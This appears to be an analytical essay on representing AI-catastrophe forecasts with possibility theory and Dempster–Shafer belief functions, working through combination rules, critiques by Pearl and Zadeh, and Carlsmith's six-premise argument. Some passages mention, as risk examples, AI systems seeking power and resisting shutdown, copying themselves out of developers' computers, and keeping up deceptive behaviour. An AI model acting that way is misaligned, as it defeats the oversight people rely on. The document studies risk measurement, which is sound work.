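Climate forecasts for the end of the century are a closer precedent for AI forecasts than weather forecasts for next week. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published a set of emissions scenarios as "equally sound", without probabilities. *Scenarios, probability and possible futures* (Ha-Duong, 2006) recounts the argument that followed. The scenarios led to a projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C by 2100, compared with a previous upper figure of 3.5 °C. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider warned that, without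 probabilities, readers would pick scenarios arbitrarily or treat them all as equally likely. Other researchers replied that nobody could give reliable probabilities for social and economic trends so far ahead.

Ha-Duong proposes possibility, read as an upper probability, as a middle course. It suits detailed scenarios. A complete path for population, income and emissions up to 2100 has almost no chance of coming true exactly, so its probability is close to 0 and uninformative. Its necessity is 0, but its possibility can be anything up to 1, depending on the strength of the evidence against it.

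The paper also recommends how to choose a small set of scenarios. At least one should have a possibility of 1, and the extreme ones should have a possibility of 1/n, where n is the number of scenarios. With three scenarios, the middle one gets 1 and each extreme gets 1/3. These values are meant to allow all the scenarios to be equally probable, so that nobody can dismiss an extreme as less probable than the rest.

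The rule doesn't achieve this aim. Equal probabilities would give the two extremes a combined probability of 2/3, but under the maximum rule, the possibility that one or the other happens is only 1/3. The middle scenario therefore has a necessity of 2/3, which makes it more probable than either extreme. Each extreme would need a possibility of 2/3 to allow equal probabilities. Assigning the same low possibility to several scenarios can be a stronger claim than assigning it to just one.

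Ha-Duong's method also assumes a complete list of futures, so it excludes surprises. The paper doesn't assign a degree of possibility to the 5.8 °C figure that prompted it, and leaves that to further empirical work.

Philosophers of climate science disagree about what counts as a possibility. Gregor Betz describes a dilemma for worst-case forecasts. If a scenario is possible only once someone has shown that it fits existing knowledge, forecasters will overlook dangers that nobody has modelled, but if it is possible until someone refutes it, the range of possibilities may become too wide to guide anyone. Betz responds by distinguishing several kinds of possibility. Joel Katzav objects to counting as possible everything that knowledge hasn't excluded, and to reading possibilities as upper probabilities. On Katzav's view, a possibility must be consistent with knowledge that is approximately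 right about the basic workings of the world.

### What could check a possibility for AI

Weather researchers can check their possibility values against past data. Le Carrer's method uses an archive of forecasts and outcomes, and Lawson can compare the ozone rules with measurements from past winters. Both approaches assume that the future will resemble the past. Lawson points out that this is risky even in the Uinta Basin, because the industrial sites and their emissions keep changing.

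Experts could write rules about AI catastrophe in Lawson's style, such as "if an AI system seeks power and nobody can shut it down, a catastrophe follows". Researchers can test some of the conditions, as they did when they measured how often models keep up a deceptive behaviour. But there is no archive of outcomes from which to estimate how often a catastrophe follows when the conditions are met.

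Testing the conditions can still lower a possibility. A chain of events can't be more possible than its least possible step. Suppose experiments gave strong evidence that AI systems can't copy themselves out of their developers' computers, and the possibility of that step fell to 0.1. Every route to catastrophe that depends on the step would then have a possibility of at most 0.1. But the possibility of catastrophe would stay at 1 if even one other route had nothing known against it.

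The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence too. If the 70 years since AI research began in 1956 are treated as trials, as with the days without a flood, the ceiling is about 4% a year. If only the systems of the past two years could have caused a catastrophe, there are two trials, and the ceiling rises to 78%. Neither figure is of much use unless past systems are a good guide to future ones.

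## Belief and plausibility, and how to combine experts who disagree

Lohn proposes measuring AI risk with belief and plausibility, which come from Dempster–Shafer theory. The statistician Arthur Dempster began the theory in 1967, and Glenn Shafer developed it in a 1976 book. Belief in an event is the weight of the evidence that implies it, and plausibility is the weight of the evidence that doesn't contradict it. Together they can show evidence for an event and evidence against it at the same time. A possibility distribution can't do this, because an event with a necessity above 0 must have a possibility of 1.

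### A die with three hidden faces

Lohn introduces belief and plausibility with a six-sided die. One face has a star, two are blank, and three are hidden. The belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one face certainly has a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden faces could also have stars. Someone who has to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has a star.

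An evidence triplet records the same information in three weights, [for, against, unknown], that add up to 1. For the die it is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the weight "for", and plausibility is "for" plus "unknown".

The weights have a clear meaning here because each face of the die comes up one time in six. An expert who assigns 0.8 to "unknown" on the AI question has no such frequency to rely on. Lohn's courtroom example is closer to the expert's situation. Mrs Peacock, a witness who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. If she is reliable, he is guilty, and if she isn't, her accusation is no evidence either way. The triplet for his guilt is therefore [0.8, 0, 0.2], and the belief in his innocence is 0, not 0.2.

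An analyst can discount an expert in the same way. Suppose an expert's triplet for catastrophe is [0.2, 0.8, 0], and the analyst considers the expert 30% reliable. The analyst multiplies the first two weights by 0.3 and moves the rest to "unknown", which gives [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Any weight not assigned to either side counts as unknown.

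### When belief becomes necessity

In general, Dempster–Shafer theory gives weights to sets of outcomes. A weight on a set means that some evidence places the outcome in that set but doesn't narrow it down further. For any event A:

Belief in A = total weight of the sets that lie entirely inside A

Plausibility of A = total weight of the sets that share at least one outcome with A

Belief and plausibility are the same as necessity and possibility when the evidence is consonant, meaning that the sets with weight lie one inside another. Dubois and colleagues cite a theorem of Shafer's that evidence is consonant if and only if its plausibilities follow the maximum rule.

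| Triplet for catastrophe | Belief and plausibility of catastrophe | Belief and plausibility of no catastrophe | Consonant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.2, 0, 0.8] | 0.2 and 1 | 0 and 0.8 | Yes |
| [0.06, 0.24, 0.7] | 0.06 and 0.76 | 0.24 and 0.94 | No |

In the top row, the set "catastrophe" lies inside the set "catastrophe or no catastrophe", so the evidence is consonant. The bottom row also has weight on "no catastrophe", which doesn't overlap with "catastrophe". The maximum rule then fails, because one of the two outcomes is certain to occur but the larger of their plausibilities is 0.94.

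Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, associate consonant evidence with information that gradually narrows down the possible answers to a question. Evidence can all allow the same answer without being consonant. Suppose half the weight of evidence supports a parcel being in the van or at the depot, and the other half supports it being in the van or with a neighbour. All of the evidence allows the van. The depot and the neighbour each have a plausibility of 0.5, but "depot or neighbour" has a plausibility of 1, whereas consonant evidence would give it 0.5.

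For a yes-or-no question, evidence is consonant only if all of it points the same way.

### From a triplet back to a probability

Lohn converts a triplet into a probability by ignoring the unknown part:

p = for / (for + against)

The formula gives 1/3 for the die. Lohn uses it to show that the concerned group in the 2023 forecasting study might have meant many different things by 25%. The triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] gives 25% with nothing unknown, and the plausibility of catastrophe is also 0.25. The triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] also gives 25%, but with a plausibility of 0.997 and almost no evidence on either side.

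Lohn also shows that the concerned group and the sceptics, whose probabilities differed by a factor of 250, could have held the same belief in catastrophe. If the sceptics' triplet was [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's was [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], both groups would have a belief of 0.0005, but their probabilities would be 0.1% and 25%, respectively. They would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe and how much is unknown.

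The formula assumes that the unknown evidence, if it came in, would divide in the same proportion as the known evidence. That is a reasonable guess for a die with half its faces showing. It becomes a very strong assumption when there is little known evidence, as a comparison with an even split of the unknown weight makes clear:

| Triplet | Lohn's formula | Unknown weight split evenly |
|---|---|---|
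| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 1 | 0.625 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.25 | 0.499 |
| [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.001 | 0.2505 |
| [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.25 | 0.4995 |
| [0, 0, 1] | Undefined | 0.5 |

Lohn suggests that the concerned group might have meant [0.25, 0, 0.75], using the word "probability" for a belief. For this triplet, the formula gives a 100% probability of catastrophe. A footnote in the brief says that ignorance works like a prior probability of 50%, but the formula is inconsistent with this. Someone who starts at 50% and updates on [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] ends up at almost exactly 50%, not at the 25% the formula gives.

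With an even split, the two triplets in the equal-belief example give probabilities only a factor of two apart. Groups with equal belief can still arrive at 0.1% and 25%, with the triplets [0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001] and [0.0005, 0.5005, 0.499]. But the sceptics then treat only 0.1% of their weight as unknown, whereas in Lohn's version half of it was. The two probabilities are therefore not enough to tell how ignorant either group thought it was.

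Lohn doesn't claim that the groups held equal beliefs, and expects from their written reasons that the concerned group put more weight on "for" and the sceptics more on "against". The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. This may mean that the groups treated ignorance differently, but nobody asked a question that would measure it. An interviewer who asks for the probability and the strength of the evidence for and against doesn't need the formula, and can also check the answers, because the probability should lie between the belief and the plausibility.

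### Two experts who may have read the same articles

Lohn next imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe. If everything else is unknown, their triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Dempster's rule multiplies each weight from one expert by each weight from the other, and gives the product to whatever the two pieces of evidence jointly imply:

| | Expert B, for: 0.2 | Expert B, unknown: 0.8 |
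|---|---|---|
| **Expert A, for: 0.15** | For: 0.03 | For: 0.12 |
| **Expert A, unknown: 0.85** | For: 0.17 | Unknown: 0.68 |

The combined belief is 0.03 + 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.32, and the plausibility is 1. Multiplying the unknown weights and subtracting the result from 1 gives the same belief more quickly.

Both triplets are consonant, so possibility theory can combine them too. Expert A gives "no catastrophe" a possibility of 0.85 and expert B gives it 0.8, while both give catastrophe a possibility of 1. The minimum rule keeps the lower possibility for each outcome, so "no catastrophe" gets 0.8 and catastrophe has a necessity of 1 − 0.8 = 0.20.

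The better answer depends on whether the experts share sources. Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, explains that Dempster's rule must not count any item of evidence twice, and quotes Dempster's warning that opinions "based on overlapping experiences" aren't independent. Shenoy (2023), in *On Distinct Belief Functions in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, restricts the rule in the same way. If ten experts read one worrying article and each arrives at a belief of 0.2, Dempster's rule gives 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.89. The minimum rule gives 0.20, which is correct because all ten beliefs rest on the same article. AI forecasters read many of the same papers, and in a Delphi study they also read one another's reasons, so Dempster's rule would badly overstate what such a panel knows.

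The minimum rule has the opposite problem when the evidence is separate. If expert A has studied deceptive models and expert B has studied failures of shutdown mechanisms, a combined belief of 0.20 leaves out everything A found. Dubois and colleagues derive the rule from the cautious principle that an analyst who doesn't know how two consonant sources overlap should adopt the least committed state of belief that is at least as informative as each source. Denœux's "cautious rule" applies a similar idea to evidence that isn't consonant, and it also gives a combined belief of 0.20 for these two experts.

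Lohn calls the combined belief of 0.32 "quite high", but it can correspond to a small change in probability. In *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (1990) translates support of degree s into a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − s), the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds. The two experts' ratios are 1.18 and 1.25. Their product, 1.47, is exactly the ratio for a support of 0.32. Someone who put catastrophe at 1% before hearing the experts should move to about 1.5%, and someone who started at 10% to 14%.

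### What to do with conflict

Lohn then supposes that the same experts regard everything else as evidence against catastrophe, so the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying the weights gives 0.03 for the case where both experts' evidence points to catastrophe and 0.68 for the case where both experts' evidence points to safety. The remaining 0.29 covers the cases where their evidence conflicts.

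Dempster's rule discards this conflict and divides the other weights by 0.71, so they add up to 1 again. Yager's rule moves the conflict to "unknown". Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for a different situation, where experts interpret the same evidence differently and the analyst wants a compromise. With two experts, it multiplies their weights within each category ("for", "against" and "unknown"), takes the square root of each product, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

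| Rule | Rest unknown | Rest against | Rest against, experts 30% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | [0.32, 0, 0.68] | [0.042, 0.958, 0] | [0.078, 0.419, 0.503] |
| Yager | [0.32, 0, 0.68] | [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] | [0.076, 0.408, 0.516] |
| Logarithmic pooling | [0.174, 0, 0.826] | [0.174, 0.826, 0] | [0.052, 0.248, 0.7] |
| Cautious | [0.20, 0, 0.80] | [0.190, 0.810, 0] | [0.059, 0.251, 0.690] |

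(The cautious rule needs some unknown weight to work with, so its middle entry is the limit as that weight shrinks to zero.)

In the middle column, the belief in catastrophe ranges from 0.03 to 0.19 for the same two experts. Dempster's rule gives 0.042, which is lower than either expert's own figure. Lohn explains that two independent experts who both provide evidence against catastrophe should make it less likely, and notes that Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. That is correct only if both experts started from 50%, because a probability alone doesn't show whether an expert found evidence for or against catastrophe. If both started from 10%, and separate research raised them to 15% and 20%, then each found evidence for catastrophe, and Bayes' theorem gives a combined probability of 28%.

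Yager's rule has a different problem, which is that its result depends on the order in which the analyst combines the experts. Suppose a third expert also gives [0.2, 0.8, 0]. If the analyst adds this expert last, the unknown weight is 0.16. If the analyst combines the two experts who agree first and then adds the other, the unknown weight is 0.13. Combining all three at once gives 0.45. Denœux notes that alternatives designed to handle conflict generally depend on the order of combination, whereas Dempster's rule doesn't.

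Lohn prefers logarithmic pooling to a simple average because it is externally Bayesian, which the brief describes as independence of order. The term means that when new evidence arrives, analysts get the same result whether they update each expert's probabilities and then pool them, or pool first and then update. The order in which experts are pooled can still matter. If an analyst pools two experts equally and then pools the result equally with a third, the third expert has half of the total influence. To treat all three equally, the analyst has to pool them together using cube roots.

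### A concerned expert and a sceptic

Lohn's two experts nearly agree, so this example uses two who don't. A concerned expert gives catastrophe a possibility of 1 and no catastrophe a possibility of 0.8, while a sceptic gives catastrophe 0.05 and no catastrophe 1. Catastrophe therefore has a necessity of 0.2 for the concerned expert, and no catastrophe has a necessity of 0.95 for the sceptic.

The minimum rule gives catastrophe a possibility of 0.05 and "no catastrophe" a possibility of 0.8. Because the experts conflict, the result is subnormal, with its highest possibility 0.2 short of 1. The maximum rule keeps the higher degree for each outcome, which gives both a possibility of 1 and makes the result vacuous.

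Denœux credits Philippe Smets with a way of choosing between the two approaches. It makes sense to keep only the possibilities that both sources allow if both are reliable, and to keep every possibility that either allows if at least one is reliable but nobody knows which. In the second case, an analyst should therefore accept the vacuous answer, even though a policymaker learns nothing from it.

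The analyst can repair the subnormal result in at least two ways. One is to divide both degrees by 0.8, which treats the conflict as irrelevant. Another is to add the missing 0.2 to both, which treats the conflict as ignorance. For the other rules, the experts' triplets are [0.2, 0, 0.8] and [0, 0.95, 0.05].

| Method | Necessity of, or belief in, catastrophe | Possibility or plausibility of catastrophe |
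|---|---|---|
| Minimum, degrees divided by 0.8 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Minimum, 0.2 added to both degrees | 0 | 0.25 |
| Maximum | 0 | 1 |
| Dempster | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Yager | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Logarithmic pooling | 0 | 1 |

Logarithmic pooling gives a vacuous answer because it multiplies weights. The concerned expert puts 0 on "against" and the sceptic puts 0 on "for", so both products are 0 and all the weight ends up on "unknown".

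The right-hand column ranges from 0.06 to 1, although the experts' opinions are the same in every row. Discounting the experts before applying Dempster's rule changes the answer about as much. The plausibility of catastrophe is 0.37 if the analyst considers both experts 70% reliable, and 0.73 if the analyst considers them 30% reliable. Discounting and then combining is one of eight combination rules that Sentz and Ferson describe. When experts disagree this much, publishing the two assessments side by side is more informative than merging them.

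### Zadeh's objection to rescaling

Zadeh's best-known criticism of Dempster's rule involves two doctors diagnosing the same patient. One gives a weight of 0.99 to a brain tumour and 0.01 to meningitis. The other gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to meningitis. Nearly all the evidence conflicts, and meningitis is the only diagnosis both doctors allow. After rescaling, Dempster's rule therefore gives meningitis a belief of 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

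The result follows from treating both doctors as infallible. If the analyst considers each doctor 99% reliable, the belief in meningitis falls to about 0.015, and the tumour and the concussion get 0.49 each. This supports an argument Denœux reports, that many failures of the rule come from a poor description of the problem. It also means that anyone using Dempster's rule on AI experts should leave some weight unknown for each expert.

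Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, written in the 1980s, go further and argue that some evidence can't be combined at all. Their condition is easiest to see with 100 equally weighted futures, which each expert labels "catastrophe", "no catastrophe" or "unknown". Two experts' evidence is combinable only if the labels can be arranged so that no future is labelled both "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe". When Lohn's experts put the rest on "against", one labels 15 futures "catastrophe" and the other labels 20. At least five futures must then carry contradictory labels, so Zadeh and Ralescu would reject the combination. They would also reject combining the concerned expert with the sceptic, who contradict each other on at least 15 futures. They would accept Lohn's version in which the rest is unknown.

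Yen (2013), in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, replies with a different model of the weights, in which this objection doesn't rule out Dempster's rule. Cattaneo, in *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources*, suggests a compromise for sources that may not be independent, which is to choose the overlap that minimizes the conflict.

### Pearl's objections

Lohn presents Pearl as a frequent critic who nonetheless agrees that belief functions "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". But in the next sentence, Pearl writes that the available methods for merging evidence into a basis for decisions can't use this richness and are challenged by simpler methods based on likelihoods.

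Pearl interprets belief in an event as the probability that the available evidence proves it. An engineer deciding whether to replace a component usually wants to know how likely it is to be faulty, not how likely the evidence is to prove it is. Likewise, a belief of 0.001 in an AI catastrophe means there is a 0.1% probability that the evidence proves one will happen, and the catastrophe itself could still be highly probable.

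Belief can also change strangely as news arrives. In one of Pearl's examples, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Peter will guess which by tossing a fair coin. Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Before the toss, neither result of the coin guarantees that Paul wins, so his belief in winning is 0. If Mary tells him the sandwich is ham, one result would guarantee a win, so his belief rises to 1/2, and the same happens if she says turkey. Pearl calls this the "spoiled sandwich" effect, because the original belief should lie between the two later ones. A government that acted on such beliefs might pay for a study that would raise its belief whatever the study found.

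Necessity doesn't have this defect, which is an advantage of restricting the theory to consonant evidence. The most possible outcome in which an event fails must be consistent with either the news or its opposite. Conditioning never lowers the degree of an outcome that is still possible, so at least one of the two pieces of news can't raise the event's necessity.

Pearl also objects to reading the gap between belief and plausibility as ignorance. Suppose one of three prisoners is guilty, each with probability 1/3. A jailer, asked to name an innocent prisoner other than the first, names the second. If the first prisoner is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how he would choose. The probability that the first prisoner is guilty could therefore be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule assigns his guilt a belief and a plausibility of exactly 1/2, which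 leaves no gap even though how the jailer would choose is still unknown.

Belief functions can't represent some ordinary states of partial knowledge. Suppose two events each have a probability of 1/2, but nobody knows how they are related. Both events and both their opposites must then each have a belief of 1/2, while no combination of the two events has any support of its own. The four weights of 1/2 would add up to 2 instead of 1. Belief functions can also mishandle conditional statements. If an expert supports "governments will regulate AI" to degree 0.9 given rapid progress and 0.7 given slow progress, the overall support should be at least 0.7. The usual encoding, which Pearl criticises, multiplies the two degrees and gives 0.63.

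Shafer (1992) answers Pearl and other interpreters by basing belief functions on standard examples, above all the partially reliable witness. That basis is sound for a witness like Mrs Peacock, who either saw the murder or didn't. An AI expert hasn't seen the future, so it is much less clear what "reliable" would mean for a forecast about 2100. Pearl's *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"* maintains that belief functions need extensive theoretical and experimental study before anyone can apply them safely.

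### Lohn's own reservations

Lohn acknowledges that the variety of combination rules and the strange results they can produce are an important shortcoming, and that no technique is always best. Lohn also concedes that belief and plausibility, like probability, attempt "to quantify the unknowable". They could be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them, or more accurate if an expert's reliability is easier to judge than the expert's claim. Lohn mainly aims to describe risk more clearly, and allows that probability may turn out to be the best tool.

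Lohn also expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers that motivate more aggressive policy action". Such numbers would be a poor reason to act, because a plausibility of 0.997 with a belief of 0.001 gives almost no information about whether a catastrophe will happen, and "no catastrophe" is just as plausible on the same evidence.

According to Lohn, the researchers who ran the 2023 study of concerned and sceptical forecasters now favour giving more weight to alternative frameworks, including belief and plausibility. Lohn cites their 2025 article in the journal *Risk Analysis*, "Belief Updating in AI-risk Debates". The 2023 study can't show whether the two extra questions would have narrowed the disagreement, because it recorded each participant's probability but not the separate strengths of the evidence for and against.

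## Putting a catastrophe estimate into possibility and necessity

Suppose a forecaster concludes that the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is between 5% and 30%. Both limits matter to a government, because the upper one shows how large the danger could be and the lower one shows that it isn't negligible. If necessity and possibility are treated as lower and upper probabilities, this range requires N = 0.05 and Π = 0.30, which no normalised possibility distribution can produce.

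### Why one limit always disappears

A normalised distribution gives degree 1 to at least one outcome, and that outcome either is a catastrophe or isn't:

- If it is, then Π(catastrophe) = 1.
- If it isn't, then Π(no catastrophe) = 1, so N(catastrophe) = 1 − 1 = 0.

Every event therefore has a possibility of 1, a necessity of 0, or both, so an event with a possibility below 1 must have a necessity of 0. Lawson plots the permitted pairs on a square, with possibility (Π) on the horizontal axis and necessity (N) on the vertical axis. The pairs all lie on the bottom and right edges, forming a reversed L.

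The forecaster can keep the upper limit by setting Π = 0.30 and N = 0, which gives a range of 0 to 30%. Keeping the lower limit requires N = 0.05 and Π = 1, which gives 5 to 100%. The first range fits the estimate more closely, but it drops the finding that the risk is at least 5%. In *On the connection between probability boxes and possibility measures*, Troffaes, Miranda and Destercke (2011) treat this limitation as a sign of the theory's "poor expressive power". They add that a possibility measure can reproduce a probability distribution exactly only if the distribution puts all its weight on one outcome.

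A longer list of outcomes doesn't help. Suppose the forecaster lists three kinds of catastrophe and two kinds of safe future:

| Outcome | Degree |
|---|---|
| Humans lose control of AI | 0.3 |
| Someone uses AI to start a pandemic | 0.2 |
| AI sets off a nuclear war | 0.1 |
| Safe, with slow progress | 1 |
| Safe, with rapid progress | 0.8 |

Catastrophe still has Π = 0.3 and N = 0. To raise its necessity to 0.05, the forecaster would have to lower the possibility of both safe futures to 0.95 or less. One of the catastrophes would then have to rise to 1, because some outcome must have degree 1. The proof doesn't depend on the number of outcomes or the event in question, so the same restriction applies to each kind of catastrophe and to every combination of them.

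Two possibility distributions can bound the probability of catastrophe both above and below, which one can't. If one gives catastrophe a possibility of 0.30 and safety 1, and the other gives catastrophe 1 and safety 0.95, then a probability of catastrophe that fits both must lie between 5% and 30%. Troffaes and colleagues prove a general version of this for p-boxes, which enclose an unknown distribution between two cumulative curves. They warn that calculating with the two distributions separately usually gives very wide limits when there are many outcomes.

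The forecaster can't merge the two distributions into one, either. The minimum rule would give catastrophe 0.30 and safety 0.95, which is subnormal. Kept apart, the two distributions amount to a probability interval in a longer notation. (Belief functions, which don't have to follow the maximum rule, can state any range.)

### Converting a single probability

Most published forecasts are single probabilities, so restating them as possibilities requires a conversion. Dubois and Prade describe two standard ones. In both, p(u) is the probability of an outcome u, and the sum runs over outcomes v, including u.

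Most specific conversion: π(u) = sum of p(v) over every v with p(v) ≤ p(u)

Inverse pignistic conversion: π(u) = sum of min(p(u), p(v)) over every v

The most specific conversion sets an outcome's possibility to the sum of all the probabilities that are no larger than the outcome's own. This gives the lowest degrees that keep every event's possibility at or above its probability. The inverse pignistic conversion, named after Smets's term for a probability used in betting, finds the least committed belief that would produce a given set of betting odds, as in the ferry example.

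Dubois and colleagues recommend the most specific conversion for frequencies from a large body of data and the inverse pignistic conversion for betting odds. A forecast of AI catastrophe is an opinion, so the inverse pignistic conversion suits it better.

A 10% forecast of catastrophe leaves 90% for no catastrophe. In the most specific conversion, the possibility of catastrophe is 0.10 and the possibility of no catastrophe is 0.10 + 0.90 = 1. In the inverse pignistic conversion, the possibility of catastrophe is min(0.10, 0.10) + min(0.10, 0.90) = 0.20, and the possibility of no catastrophe is again 1. The necessity of catastrophe is therefore 0 in both conversions.

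| Probability of catastrophe | Most specific: Π, N | Inverse pignistic: Π, N |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01, 0 | 0.02, 0 |
| 10% | 0.10, 0 | 0.20, 0 |
| 49% | 0.49, 0 | 0.98, 0 |
| 51% | 1, 0.51 | 1, 0.02 |
| 90% | 1, 0.90 | 1, 0.80 |

Any forecast up to 50% gets a necessity of 0, so the necessity adds no information for most published estimates of AI catastrophe. The most specific conversion also jumps at 50%. Moving a forecast from 49% to 51% raises the possibility from 0.49 to 1 and the necessity from 0 to 0.51.

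Neither conversion adds information about the evidence behind a forecast. Both are reversible, as Dubois and colleagues point out, so a reader who sees Π = 0.20 can halve it to recover the original 10%. A forecaster who has studied the question for ten years and one who guessed get the same pair if they both said 10%. The formula doubles every yes-or-no forecast below 50%, however good the evidence for it, so the doubled figure is not a margin for ignorance.

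The result also depends on how the forecaster divides up the safe futures. If the forecaster splits the 90% into three equally probable futures, the inverse pignistic conversion gives catastrophe a possibility of 4 × 0.10 = 0.40. If the forecaster splits it into nine, all ten outcomes have a probability of 10%, so both conversions give every outcome a possibility of 1 and the statement about catastrophe becomes uninformative.

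Dubois and Prade show that dividing every probability by the largest, which would give catastrophe a possibility of 0.10/0.90 = 0.11, can make an event's possibility lower than its probability. If three outcomes have probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, the two smaller ones each get a possibility of 0.33. By the maximum rule, the possibility that one or the other happens is also 0.33, which is below its probability of 40%.

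### Ten small dangers, or one danger for fifty years

The maximum rule causes more serious trouble when risks accumulate. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe by ten independent routes, each with a probability of 0.1. The probability of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. If each route has a possibility of 0.1 instead, the possibility of at least one catastrophe is still 0.1.

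| Danger | Probability of at least one catastrophe | Possibility, by the maximum rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent routes, 0.1 each | 0.65 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 a year for 50 years | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 a year for 500 years | 0.99 | 0.01 |

A government that relied on the right-hand column would see no difference between running a risk for one year and running it for 500 years. The same problem arises with the number of companies building dangerous systems. Carlsmith (2022) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that "small risks can accumulate" across many systems, and that more developers mean more danger because some will be careless. Under the maximum rule, a twentieth developer adds nothing to the possibility of catastrophe unless it is more dangerous than each of the other nineteen.

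The maximum rule fails here when someone reads possibility as an upper probability and sets the limit for each route separately. *A geometric and game-theoretic study of the conjunction of possibility measures* (2014) states that, for upper probabilities in general, the limit for two exclusive events together is at most the sum of their separate limits. Ten limits of 0.1 therefore allow a total probability as high as 1. Assigning a possibility of 0.1 to "at least one" is a much stronger claim, because it limits the combined probability of the ten routes to 10%.

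That claim is consistent, but a forecaster who says "each route has a probability of at most 10%" means something different. If ten mutually exclusive routes each have a possibility of 0.1 and safety has a possibility of 1, the betting reading gives a probability of about 0.9% for each route and 9% for the ten combined.

Whether 0.1 is the right total depends on the reasons behind it. Suppose developers can almost certainly shut down any AI system, which would block all ten routes at once. If this makes safety certain to degree 0.9, then 0.1 is a fair total. But if ten separate safeguards each block one route, and each has an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that they all work is only 35%. The individual routes have the same degrees in both cases.

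The other readings don't solve the maximum rule's problem. On an ordinal scale, the rule gives no numerical estimate that could be wrong, but it also can't represent fifty years as more dangerous than one. On the order-of-magnitude reading, the rule is a good approximation for a few tiny risks, but not for fifty years at 1% a year.

Assuming that the routes are independent does not change the result. *Decentralised possibilistic inference with applications to target tracking* (2022) uses the usual definition of independence for numerical possibilities, in which the degree of a combination is the product of the separate degrees. A combination in which exactly one route leads to catastrophe then has degree 0.1 × 1⁹ = 0.1. Combinations with more catastrophes have lower degrees, so the maximum is still 0.1.

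Troffaes and colleagues discuss a formula that does account for accumulation. With n independent sources of risk, it replaces each degree π with 1 − (1 − π)ⁿ before applying the minimum rule. For the ten routes, this gives "at least one catastrophe" a possibility of 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65, which is correct, but it also raises each route from 0.1 to 0.65. This is unavoidable under the maximum rule, because the whole can have a possibility of 0.65 only if some part does, and nothing distinguishes one route from another. The forecaster therefore has to understate the total or overstate the parts. If nothing is known about how the routes are related, the corresponding formula gives "at least one" a possibility of 1, which is vacuous.

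### Carlsmith's six premises

Arguments with several steps raise the opposite problem, because all the steps must be true for the catastrophe to happen. In a well-known example, Carlsmith estimates the probability that AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. His report uses six premises, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. The figures date from 2021, and in May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

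| Premise | Probability | Π, most specific | Π, inverse pignistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an acceptable cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how to gain power | 65% | 1 | 1 |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 1 | 1 |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 1 | 1 |
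| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 1 | 1 |
| All six, multiplied | 5% | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| All six, by minimum | – | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The necessity is 0 in every version. Multiplying the probabilities before converting them gives a possibility of 0.05 or 0.10 instead. The same estimate can therefore produce six different possibilities, from 0.05 to 0.80, depending on the formula and on when the conversion happens.

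The four premises above 50% all get a possibility of 1 and drop out of the calculation. If Carlsmith had given each of them 51%, the probability of catastrophe would have been about 1%, but all four possibilities in the last two rows would have stayed the same. The most specific conversion with multiplication gives 0.16, which is the probability of catastrophe if those four premises were certain. This is a valid but loose upper limit on the 5%.

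Carlsmith worried that the number of premises might distort the result, since people are reluctant to give any single premise a very high probability. As a check, his report restates the argument in three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. But under the most specific conversion, the possibility of catastrophe roughly halves, from 0.40 to 0.20 when the premises are combined by taking the minimum and from 0.16 to 0.07 when they are multiplied.

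Possibility theory does protect long arguments from this bias, because adding another fairly probable premise doesn't lower the conclusion's possibility, but the protection goes much too far. If an argument has twenty steps, each with a probability of 60% given the earlier ones, its conclusion has a probability of about 0.004%. In the most specific conversion, every step has a possibility of 1, so the conclusion does too. Failure at each step has a possibility of 0.4, so the maximum rule also gives failure somewhere in the argument a possibility of 0.4. The conclusion therefore has a necessity of 0.6. If necessity is read as a lower probability, this almost certainly false conclusion is at least 60% probable.

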